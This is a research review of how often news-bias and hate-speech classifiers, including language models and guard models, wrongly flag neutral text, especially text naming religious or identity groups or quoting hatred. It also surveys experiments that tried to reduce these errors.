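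The paper doesn't name the class, but it must be "biased". At most 22% of BASIL's sentences contain a marked bias, so a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.44. Scores as low as 0.32 and 0.24 match those of a program that flags about 80% and 90% of sentences at random, which implies similar false-positive rates. Fahs and colleagues did not test chat models and used only one phrasing of the question, so the result does not extend to the language models people now use for this work.

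### How a good score can hide wrong flags

The clearest published counts for chat models come from an older paper, Menzner and Leidner's *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (2024). The researchers tested three language models on 1,551 sentences from American news outlets, of which crowd workers had judged 1,018 biased and 533 unbiased. The instructions defined nine kinds of bias. Each model saw the sentences in blocks of ten and then one at a time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred of the labelled sentences for the block test and on 50 for the single-sentence test. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of wrong flags.

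| Model | Sentences shown | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ten at a time | 86% | 95% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | One at a time | 69% | 93% | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, trained further | Ten at a time | 35% | 79% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5, trained further | One at a time | 16% | 54% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | Ten at a time | 26% | 73% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | One at a time | 78% | 99% | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 | Ten at a time | 45% | 57% | 0.63 |
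| Llama 2 | One at a time | 98% | over 99% | 0.79 |

When given one sentence at a time, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, flagged almost everything and still had an F1 of 0.79. A program that flagged every sentence would have scored the same, because two-thirds of the sentences were biased and F1 doesn't count neutral sentences correctly left unflagged. Giving GPT-4 single sentences raised its F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, which Menzner and Leidner describe as an improvement, but also tripled its false-positive rate to 78%. Anyone choosing a detector by F1 would therefore have picked a setting that wrongly flagged most neutral sentences.

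The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 86% of neutral sentences in blocks of ten when the instructions included definitions of bias, and 65% when they didn't. Listing nine things to look for may make a model more likely to find one of them. Shah and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a list of seven, but the same experiment would need to be run on a newer model to know whether the effect persists.

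These rates are out of date, since all three models are several generations old. They are also probably somewhat too high, because some of the crowd's "unbiased" labels are doubtful. For example, the crowd labeled as unbiased a sentence that lists four senators who used private jets and says that eliminating air travel "strikes particularly close to" their homes. GPT-3.5 classified it as biased, and many readers would agree.

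### Reported speech and unflattering facts

Menzner and Leidner also examined the models' errors. One neutral sentence reported a Gallup poll's finding that women are still more likely than men to do the laundry and the cleaning. A model labeled it gender bias on the grounds that it reinforced traditional roles, although the reporter had only passed on the poll's result. Similarly, sentences that merely mentioned "fake" could be labeled "fake news".

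Another sentence described white nationalists in Charlottesville, Virginia, protesting the removal of a Confederate monument, some of them waving Nazi flags. The model flagged it as a possible negative portrayal of the group. It mistook an unflattering fact for hostility from the reporter, which is a different error from misreading a quotation. Menzner and Leidner saw this repeatedly in reports of criminal or unethical conduct.

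The researchers conjecture that the models cannot properly handle reported speech, or distinguish language from statements about language. Their conclusion presents this as a finding about all the models, but they did not count such errors or compare quoted statements with unquoted ones. The conjecture does fit the articles about Gandhi, the former vice-president and the party in Odisha. Each reports a claim by someone with a political interest, and GPT-4o mini attributed a bias to the article.

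Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025), in *To Bias or Not to Bias*, found a similar error in DA-RoBERTa, a detector trained first on Wikipedia sentences that editors had rewritten to be more neutral, and then on BABE. It flagged this sentence, which BABE's experts had labelled unbiased: "It is therefore no surprise that Ocasio-Cortez has embraced the term 'Democratic socialism.'" The model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each word, were concentrated on "Democratic socialism". The researchers concluded that the model had learned to associate political terms with bias whatever the context. But the term is also quoted, so this example does not show whether the error came from the political words or the quotation.

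Ghosh and colleagues write that DA-RoBERTa produces "many false positives" but give no number. Their own detector, a RoBERTa model trained only on BABE, had a macro-F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for DA-RoBERTa. That advantage may be inflated. They describe training the detector on all of BABE and then testing it on parts of it, so if they used the same copy of the model for both, the test sentences were already in its training data.

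High attention to a word doesn't prove that the word caused the flag. A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the score changes. Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) did this with real articles in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*. Their classifier assigns topics rather than detecting bias. It learned its topics from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007, and one was the dated label "blacks". The researchers gave it two stories about discrimination against Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Fox News story scored 0.35 for that label, above the threshold of 0.2, mainly because it contained the word "racism". The CNN story scored 0.04. An article about the Black Lives Matter movement scored only 0.02, because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM". At least with a classifier of this older type, one word can decide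 whether a real news article crosses the threshold.

### Newer models and human readers

More recent language models sometimes rate news as less biased than people do. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans each rated six news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated all 300 articles in the collection. The people's ratings averaged 3.11, while the models' averages ranged from 2.09 to 2.45.

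This is evidence against the idea that language models generally over-flag news, but it doesn't show whether they over-flag neutral reporting. The study does not report ratings for neutral articles separately, and a model with a low average could still rate some of them too high. The study also left out religious bias, and its articles covered politics, social issues, the economy and science.

Its main finding is that bias ratings depend on the definition given. Wessel and colleagues wrote three definitions for each kind of bias, all taken from concepts in the research literature, and gave each person one of them. People's average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 if the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 if it concerned demeaning labels. The models' ratings usually varied more with the definition. For political bias, the gap between the highest and lowest average was 0.19 points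 among people, 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.76 for GPT-4o. Making a definition longer without changing its meaning had little effect. The choice of definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, where the decision to flag is least certain. So the missing word "unfair" in Shah and colleagues' instructions may have made a difference, although nobody has tested that change.

GPT-4o and Claude agreed much more with each other than with people. Their ratings of the same articles had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, compared with 0.26 to 0.51 between models and people. Using a second model to check the first one's labels is therefore a poor substitute for human reading, since both models may make the same mistakes.

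Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, found even less agreement. Six people rated 11 news articles, along with versions that GPT-4o had edited or rewritten, on a political scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right). A language model also rated them, using instructions adapted from a public tool for examining the tone and political lean of each day's top stories (*Media Bias Detector*, 2025). Its ratings matched the human ones for 21% of the texts. The model was fairly accurate on right-leaning articles but rated almost every neutral one as left-leaning. Kaeberlein and Alikhani speculate that the model's own leanings made neutral text look left-wing.

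For a publisher, a "left-leaning" label on a neutral story is as much a false positive as a "biased" label. Still, the study is very small, the raters were people the researchers could easily recruit, and an exact match on a seven-point scale is a demanding test. The researchers had also shortened the tool's original scale from eleven points to seven, so the results may not apply to the tool itself. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, where GPT without any training examples agreed best with human labels of political bias in news. The other models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and FLAN, so the comparison shows only that GPT did better than older alternatives.

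### No error rates by topic

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give separate rates for how often a bias detector wrongly flags neutral news on religion, politics and other subjects. The standard datasets are badly suited to measuring this. BABE consists of sentences on 12 controversial topics and BASIL consists of political news, so neither offers an uncontroversial subject, such as sport, for comparison. Religion is scarce even in BABE. *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to find words associated with particular groups in BABE's sentences. The model found 1,232 politicians' names and 464 words for political affiliations, but only 97 words connected with religion.

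Shah and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a model flags neutral articles, because they had whole articles from six domains and a model's label for each. People would still have to read a sample from every domain, without seeing the model's labels, and decide which articles are neutral. The 415 articles on religion would be enough for a useful estimate if most of them are neutral.

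## Why topic words trigger flags: tests with constructed sentences

Real articles differ in many ways at once, so when a model wrongly flags one, it is hard to tell whether a word, a quotation or the whole subject caused the error. Researchers can separate these causes by writing the sentences themselves and changing one thing at a time. They have mostly changed the names of groups, because older classifiers had learned from their training examples to flag harmless sentences simply for containing a word like "gay" or "Muslim".

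### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

Hateful texts are so rare that a developer who labelled tweets at random would pay annotators to read thousands of harmless ones for every few dozen hateful ones, so developers look where they expect to find hatred. For example, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues collected 159,320 tweets through hashtags about the virus and East Asia for *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020). They drew 10,000 of these at random, and another 10,000 that used one of 97 hashtags their annotators had marked as negative towards East Asia. Of these 20,000 tweets, 19.5% were hostile.

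A set like this has plenty of hostile examples, but the words that hostile people favour are also far more common in it than in ordinary conversation. Vidgen and colleagues anticipated this problem and replaced the hashtags with neutral placeholders, but their best classifier still reacted to phrases such as "Made in China". It also labelled tweets as hostile to East Asia when they attacked India or the World Health Organization and only mentioned China. Overall, it misclassified 8.4% of the neutral tweets.

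The imbalance can also arise without any search for hostile hashtags, because people use the names of some groups as insults. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw first clearly diagnosed this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They had trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and it gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments.

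These figures allow an estimate of how often a comment containing a given word was toxic:

Toxic share of comments with the word = (share of toxic comments with the word × base rate) ÷ share of all comments with the word

In the researchers' test set, which came from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The last column of this table uses that figure as the base rate.

| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Comments with the word that were toxic (estimated) |
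|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded and some of the counts are small. For example, the training data contained only about 130 comments with the word "muslim", of which perhaps 25 were toxic.

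If 58% of comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments, a classifier in training makes fewer errors by raising the score whenever the word appears. The type of network Dixon and colleagues used could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a plain statement, but the training data had too few harmless comments with the word for this shortcut to produce many errors. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in length as well as vocabulary.

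Jigsaw's slides for a 2019 talk, published by the conference organiser Data Council, list toxicity scores for some purely factual sentences. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the first sentence, which could open a story in a local newspaper.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that safety classifiers flag neutral or supportive comments because identity terms often appear in abusive training examples.

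### The people who label the examples

Unbalanced examples are only one possible source of the association. Borkan and colleagues also mention the make-up of a site's users and the biases of the people who label the comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) studied labellers in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*.

One study used 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hateful content, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled. It trained a version of BERT on a random 80% of the posts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. For each group name, it divided the number of wrong flags by the number of posts containing the name. This ratio averaged 0.58, and was 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for several names, including "bisexual". The usual false-positive rates would be at least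 as high, because they divide by acceptable posts only.

Some of these ratios rest on very few posts. Each post was in the test portion in about 20 of the 100 runs, so the median group name, with about 800 predictions, appeared in roughly 40 posts. The rarest name, "non-binary", had 13 predictions, almost certainly all for one post. The classifier also performed poorly overall, with an F1 of 0.48. The exact ratio for any one group therefore means little, but the pattern across groups is more informative.

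Psychologists often describe stereotypes by competence and by warmth, which covers traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness. Davani and colleagues scored each group name on both by measuring how closely English text associates it with lists of words for each trait. The classifier wrongly flagged more posts about groups that scored low. A one-point higher competence score went with about 20% fewer wrong flags, and a one-point higher warmth score with about 8% fewer. The classifier also missed more hatred against the low-scoring groups.

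The labels probably contributed to this, because the research assistants disagreed more often about posts that named these groups. But people may also attack these groups more often on Gab, and the study did not separate the two effects. Labellers' stereotypes also don't always shift labels in the same direction. In another part of the study, 857 American adults labelled 56 posts, and those who considered a group more competent found slightly more hatred in posts about it. But the trained assistants were less likely to label a post hateful if it named a group with a high competence score.

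### Changing only the name

Gab posts about Buddhists and about bisexual people differ in more than the group they name, so a difference in flag rates doesn't prove that the name caused the flags. A cleaner test fills the blank in one sentence, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", with different groups and compares how the classifier rates each version. Dixon and colleagues used 51 identity terms to build 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic and half harmless.

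Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, did the same on a much larger scale. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, including 13 religious and 17 ideological ones, and tested them on seven systems. The same hateful sentences about "Christians" received an average score of 0.59 from GPT-4o and 0.97 from Mistral's moderation service. For "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's.

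Across all the systems, hateful sentences scored 0.74 on average when they targeted religious groups and 0.56 when they targeted ideological ones. The gap may be appropriate, since most definitions of hate speech protect religions but not political opinions. But if the groups' names have a similar effect in neutral sentences, reporting on religion would score closer to the flagging threshold than reporting on politics.

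Fasching and Lelkes also wrote 60,000 neutral and 318,750 positive sentences to check for false positives. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, a summary from their university's Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Many people would object to that sentence too, so it is a weak example of a false positive, but it does show that one word could still outweigh the rest of a sentence in some 2024 systems.

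The best-known collection of such sentences is HateCheck, from 2021, which contains 3,728 short English statements checked by people. It covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck sorts its statements into 29 types, so a researcher can see which types a classifier gets wrong. The acceptable types are meant to be difficult to classify. They include neutral and friendly statements that name a group, slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and words that are slurs in only one of their meanings. Others quote a hateful statement to condemn it, or abuse a person without attacking any protected group.

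### Four language models in September 2026

Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model to label a statement as hateful or non-hateful and to give a short reason. To compare groups, they used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in with all seven groups. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are non-hateful.

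The models' balanced accuracy on the full collection ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Because this measure gives hateful and acceptable statements equal weight, a model could have wrongly flagged at most 9.4% of the acceptable statements at the lower score and 6.8% at the higher, even if it caught every hateful one. Some of the wrong flags are on personal abuse that HateCheck counts as acceptable.

To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated an excess error rate:

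Excess for a group = average over all templates of (error on the group's version − mean error on the other six versions)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model wrongly flags the Muslim version of one sentence but passes the other six versions, the excess for Muslims rises by about one percentage point, because there are 96 acceptable templates. If the model flags all seven versions, the excess doesn't change for any group.

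Most differences between groups in wrong flags shrank towards zero on these matched sentences. DeepSeek had no excess for women or immigrants, and Hy4's figure for each was −0.3 points. GLM's 3.6-point excess for Black people amounts to three or four sentences. MiniMax had a 2.6-point excess for immigrants (95% interval 0.0 to 6.1).

Much of the apparent gap between groups came from HateCheck's 81 templates with reclaimed slurs, which exist for only some of the groups. A model that handles these templates badly, as GLM did, will look biased against those groups even if it treats their ordinary names the same as other groups' names.

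The group named also affected the models' verdicts on hateful statements, but there it led them to miss hatred. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

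Hy4 was also lenient about immigrants. It classified "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on policy, although HateCheck labels it hateful. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and when Wang and Song added it, Hy4's excess of missed statements about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. On this subject at least, the model was more likely to miss hostility than its results on other groups would suggest.

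### Quotation

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quote hatred in order to oppose it, or 15.6%. Its stated reasons showed that it had detected the quotation marks and flagged the text anyway. One reason was that the text repeated a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The errors were spread evenly over the seven groups, so comparing the groups could not have revealed them. The Wilson interval for the rate is about 11% to 22%, but the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because many of the statements differ only in the group named.

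In these four models, a group's name alone seems to cause fewer wrong flags than it did in the classifiers of 2017 to 2021, and quotation looks like the larger remaining problem. The evidence about names is stronger because it comes from all four models, while the quotation figure comes from MiniMax, which had the lowest balanced accuracy of the four. The comparison over time is also rough, because Davani and colleagues tested real Gab posts and Wang and Song tested invented sentences.

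The swap test also cannot detect a model that overreacts equally to all seven groups, because it compares them only with each other. All seven are frequent targets of hatred, so detecting this would require a comparison with sentences about groups that are not, such as dentists or cyclists. The upper limit on wrong flags suggests that any such effect is modest in these models, at least on HateCheck's sentences.

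### Smaller models and sentences from the web

Other recent tests are less reassuring about names. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes a sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as very hard but also freeing. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it, while Gemma-2-9B did not. A single sentence can't show how common this error is, but Dixon and colleagues described the same kind of error nine years earlier. Small open models are cheap to run on large amounts of text, so their errors matter even if larger models do better.

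In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested seven classifiers on real sentences from web pages. Four were filters that developers apply to training data, and three were guard models, which are language models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The guard model Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively.

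These rates are high partly because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. The sentences also weren't matched, so those about transgender people may have differed in subject or tone from those about cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. That gap could easily come from a batch of similar pages on one sensitive subject.

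Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. That is strong evidence of over-flagging in the sample. However, Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of wrong flags among all the guard models' flags could be lower.

The study looked at gender and region but not religion. Of the flags that Qwen3Guard raised on sentences no filter had flagged, 22.8% were for "politically sensitive" content. Alibaba built that category into the model, so a flag on a neutral sentence about politics may be correct under the model's rules.

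### What short invented sentences leave out

Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, criticise HateCheck's statements as generic and simpler in structure than real text. Their subject matter is a bigger problem for a news publisher, because Muslims are the only religious group among HateCheck's seven target groups and the templates compare no political parties. A model could pass every test and still flag reports on Hindu festivals or Catholic bishops.

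A word that dominates a six-word sentence has much less influence in a 600-word article, which may make a wrong flag less likely. But an article also contains many more words that could trigger a classifier, and it may include several quotations.

HateCheck's quotations are in one respect easier to classify than those in news stories, because the writer openly condemns the quoted words. A news story often attributes an insult to a politician and moves on to the reply. MiniMax's error rate of 15.6% on quotations that the writer openly condemns may therefore understate its error rate on news, although the fuller context of an article could help it.

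The swap test would work less cleanly on real articles. In a constructed sentence, "Muslims" can replace "immigrants" and the sentence still makes sense. Changing "Hindu" to "Muslim" in the report on the eight drownings would leave Muslims performing Hindu rites for their ancestors, and a model might react to that oddity instead of the name. Keeping each version believable would require rewriting the surrounding details, and every rewritten detail would be another possible cause of a flag.

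## Experiments that tried to reduce wrong flags

The easiest way to reduce wrong flags is to raise the score threshold for flagging a text, but the classifier then misses more hate speech. Another method is worthwhile only if it wrongly flags less neutral text than a higher threshold would while missing the same amount of hate speech. Researchers have tried changing the training examples, the training method, the instructions given to language models, and what happens to a text after scoring. They have seldom tested these changes on news.

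### Adding neutral examples

Dixon and colleagues had traced their classifier's wrong flags to training comments in which words such as "gay" appeared too often in abuse. For each affected word, they added enough harmless passages containing it to bring the toxic share of texts with that word down to about 10%, the share in the whole collection. "Gay" appeared in roughly 640 training comments, about 370 of them toxic, so that word alone would have needed some 3,200 harmless passages. The researchers also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short.

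Harmless comments with these words were too rare to collect cheaply, so the researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. They checked 1,000 passages, and 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages to the original 127,820 comments.

They tested the result on their 77,000 constructed sentences. To find out whether any extra text would have helped, they also trained a version with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. They measured how much the false-positive rate varied from one group's name to another:

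Spread = sum over all terms of |overall false-positive rate − rate for sentences with the term|

The spread was 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 with random passages and 52.9 with the targeted ones. Each figure is a sum over 51 terms, which can't exceed 51 if each rate lies between 0 and 1, so the figures probably add up the ten training runs of each version. If so, a typical term's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 10 after it. The AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959, so the changed classifier probably missed little additional abuse.

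A smaller spread means more equal treatment but not necessarily fewer wrong flags, and the paper gives no overall false-positive rate. The method also depends on knowing in advance which words trigger wrong flags. Adding neutral sentences about gay people would not stop a classifier from reacting to "ritual" or "shaheed".

### Penalising reliance on group names

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports the most useful experiment for publishers, because it tested remedies on newspaper articles. The researchers trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They also trained a simpler classifier that only weighs individual words, and picked 25 group terms from the words it weighted most strongly towards hatred. Nine of the terms concern religion, including "muslim", "jewish" and "allah". Only one, which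 the paper spells "democat", concerns party politics.

The test set was 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms, with about 500 for each. Nobody checked the articles for hate speech. The researchers assumed there was none except in quotations, and counted every flag as wrong. That assumption is reasonable for most of the newspaper, though a few opinion pieces might break it. Because every article counts as acceptable, the false-positive rate is 100% minus the accuracy in the paper.

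Plain BERT was 77.8% accurate, so it wrongly flagged 22.2% of the articles. One passage it labelled hateful said that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". The rate for the whole newspaper would probably be lower, because the researchers selected articles containing the words most likely to trigger wrong flags. They had also given hateful posts ten times the weight of others in training, which probably increased the number of wrong flags.

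The crudest fix was to delete the 25 terms from every text, in both training and testing. Wrong flags on the news articles fell to 10.2%, but the classifier also missed more hatred on Gab, and its F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.634. Without the word "Muslims", a classifier has trouble telling an attack on Muslims from abuse aimed at nobody in particular.

The researchers' own remedy, explanation regularization, leaves the words in place but penalises the classifier for relying on them. It starts by estimating how much a word contributes to the score:

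φ(w) = average of [s(text) − s(text with w blanked out)]

Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". The average covers many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near w. It therefore captures what the word adds whatever its neighbours are. Training then minimises:

Total loss = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

Training minimizes L′, the usual penalty for wrong answers, plus an extra penalty for relying on group terms. For each group term in the text, the extra penalty is α times the square of the term's average effect on the score, so α sets its strength. If "muslim" adds 2 to the score in any context, the extra penalty is 4α. If it adds 0.5, the penalty is only 0.25α. The classifier can still react to a group's name next to an insult, because that effect comes from the combination and mostly disappears when the name's effect is averaged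 across contexts.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column is an estimate from the paper's precision and recall.

| Version | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | F1 on Gab | Harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 22.2% | 33.2% | 0.679 | about 9% |
| Terms deleted | 10.2% | 39.9% | 0.634 | about 9% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 31.0% | 0.695 | about 9% |
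| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 30.6% | 0.667 | about 12% |

The strong penalty more than halved the wrong flags on news without missing more hatred, which a higher threshold could not have done. However, it increased wrong flags on Gab itself. A change in the words the classifier relied on most may explain why. Before the penalty, they included "mosques", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". Afterwards, "blamed", "punished" and "accusing" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of group names. But these words are also common in political and crime reporting, so they could cause other wrong flags.

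The results also varied a lot between training runs. The standard deviation of the wrong-flag rate on news was 4.8 points for plain BERT, 5.0 with the weak penalty and 2.6 with the strong one. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen run with the weak penalty would flag more news articles than a randomly chosen run of plain BERT about one time in five, and a run with the strong penalty would do so about one time in a hundred. A developer who trained each version only once could easily conclude that the weak penalty had no effect or a very large one. The share of missed hatred varied even more, so its slight drop under both penalties could be due to chance.

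A second experiment trained classifiers on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and tested them on 5,000 *New York Times* articles containing ten of the terms. Plain BERT wrongly flagged only 7.7% of these articles, and the strong penalty reduced that to 4.6%. Deleting the terms made almost no difference. However, the strong penalty lowered the F1 of classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront from 0.428 to 0.392, which was no better than deleting the terms.

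Google's article *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) describes a training penalty that needs no word list. The penalty grows as a classifier's scores for harmless texts associated with one group diverge from its scores for those associated with another. Developers need group labels for only a small sample of texts. Google had already used the method in several classifiers that moderate content, but the article gives no error rates.

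### Teaching a language model use and mention

People who use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Gligorić and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4, which had wrongly labelled 8.9% of replies to hate speech as hateful. They added a definition of use and mention and stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful. They also gave worked examples that showed how to decide whether the offensive words were used or mentioned before choosing a label, and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step in the same way.

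The explanation alone reduced the wrong flags to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%. Everything together reduced them to 1.6%. The share of hateful statements that GPT-4 missed rose from 20.0% to 22.4%. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The percentages fit a sample of about 90 replies, so the change amounts to six or seven fewer wrong flags and about two more missed hateful statements.

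It is uncertain how well this would work for news, which contains fewer signs of disapproval than counterspeech. In a parallel test on misinformation, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when the reply condemned the false claim with strong words such as "fake" or "lies". The researchers also warn that people could disguise hateful posts as counterspeech to get past a more lenient classifier.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the problem has outlived it, as MiniMax M3.1 Flash's errors on quoted hatred show.

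### Giving models more of the rules

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested whether models make better decisions when their instructions contain more of a platform's rules. They used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled themselves under its policy. The shortest instructions were a 242-word list of forbidden kinds of content. Other versions added 1,574 words on the principles behind the policy, 1,198 words on what each label covers and exempts, or both. The exemptions allow harsh political criticism, and factual reporting is welcome under the principles.

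Of 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the researchers judged 2.7% to be unsafe. Models given only the list of labels flagged far more. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%, so most of the flags that disappeared must have been wrong. The detailed rules reduced flagging in every model, and the principles reduced it in most.

Wrong flags remained common even with the full policy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model, caught 67% of the unsafe posts, and 45% of its flags were wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 58%, and 69% of its flags were wrong. Their false-positive rates were only about 1.5% and 3.6%, but unsafe posts were so rare that a large share of the flags were still wrong.

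The study's closest test of news used another 1,000 posts from verified organisations, split equally among news media, government, universities, science and technology, and charities and campaign groups. The researchers judged all of them acceptable. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, flagged none. Only about 200 of the posts came from news media, so this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate on news posts of up to about 1.5%.

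The sample was probably easier to classify than a normal day's news, though, because the researchers had removed every post that Bluesky's own system had labelled and every post that quoted another post. These filters would have removed news posts that Bluesky had wrongly labelled, along with many that repeat someone else's words.

For the best model, examples of past decisions worked about as well as written rules, but the choice of examples mattered. Across ten models, the average false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% when the models saw typical examples of each label and 28.7% when they saw the past cases most similar to the post being classified. Using the most similar cases would probably also cause more wrong flags on reports about religious disputes, because the most similar flagged posts would be hateful posts about religion.

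Guard models improved when given new rules but still did worse than general-purpose ones. Under its own rules, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of the organisations' posts, and all of these flags were wrong. With Bluesky's rules it flagged 4.5%, and it caught 50% of the unsafe random posts instead of 42%. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model from which Meta made Llama Guard, flagged only 2.0% of the organisations' posts and caught 83% of the unsafe random ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that training on one fixed set of categories makes a model harder to steer towards another.

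### Where written rules stop helping

Longer rules contain more exceptions, and models handle exceptions poorly. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with a policy of about 20 rules, and asked them to name exactly the rules that each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others or extra conditions. When the researchers also rewrote the policies with invented concepts, it succeeded in 12.9%.

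Naming every broken rule is much harder than deciding whether to flag a text, and none of the conversations were news. Still, an exemption for reporting is the kind of exception GPT-5.5 had trouble with. No list of exceptions can cover every case either. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that written policies leave some cases for the model to settle itself. Neumann (2026) likewise argues in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that written instructions alone can't fully control a model's behaviour.

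A more basic question is whether models follow the rule in front of them or fall back on a general sense of what is harmful. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models the same texts under three different rules:

- The wording rule forbids offensive or sensitive language that is severe, repeated or central to the text.
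- The intent rule forbids texts whose author personally endorses or encourages harm.
- The guidance rule forbids practical instructions for causing harm.

An article that quotes a threat without endorsing it should pass the intent rule. The wording rule is too broad for news, so a report on a massacre might fail it.

Under the wording rule, all four models flagged too much. Some flagged the proverb "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", although the rule allows mild and incidental language. Under the intent rule, most errors on online comments were violations the models missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 75% of the comments that broke this rule, GPT-5.2 missed 67%, and two older open models missed 38% and 48%. Judging only the author's intent might therefore protect reporting but miss much of the hostility.

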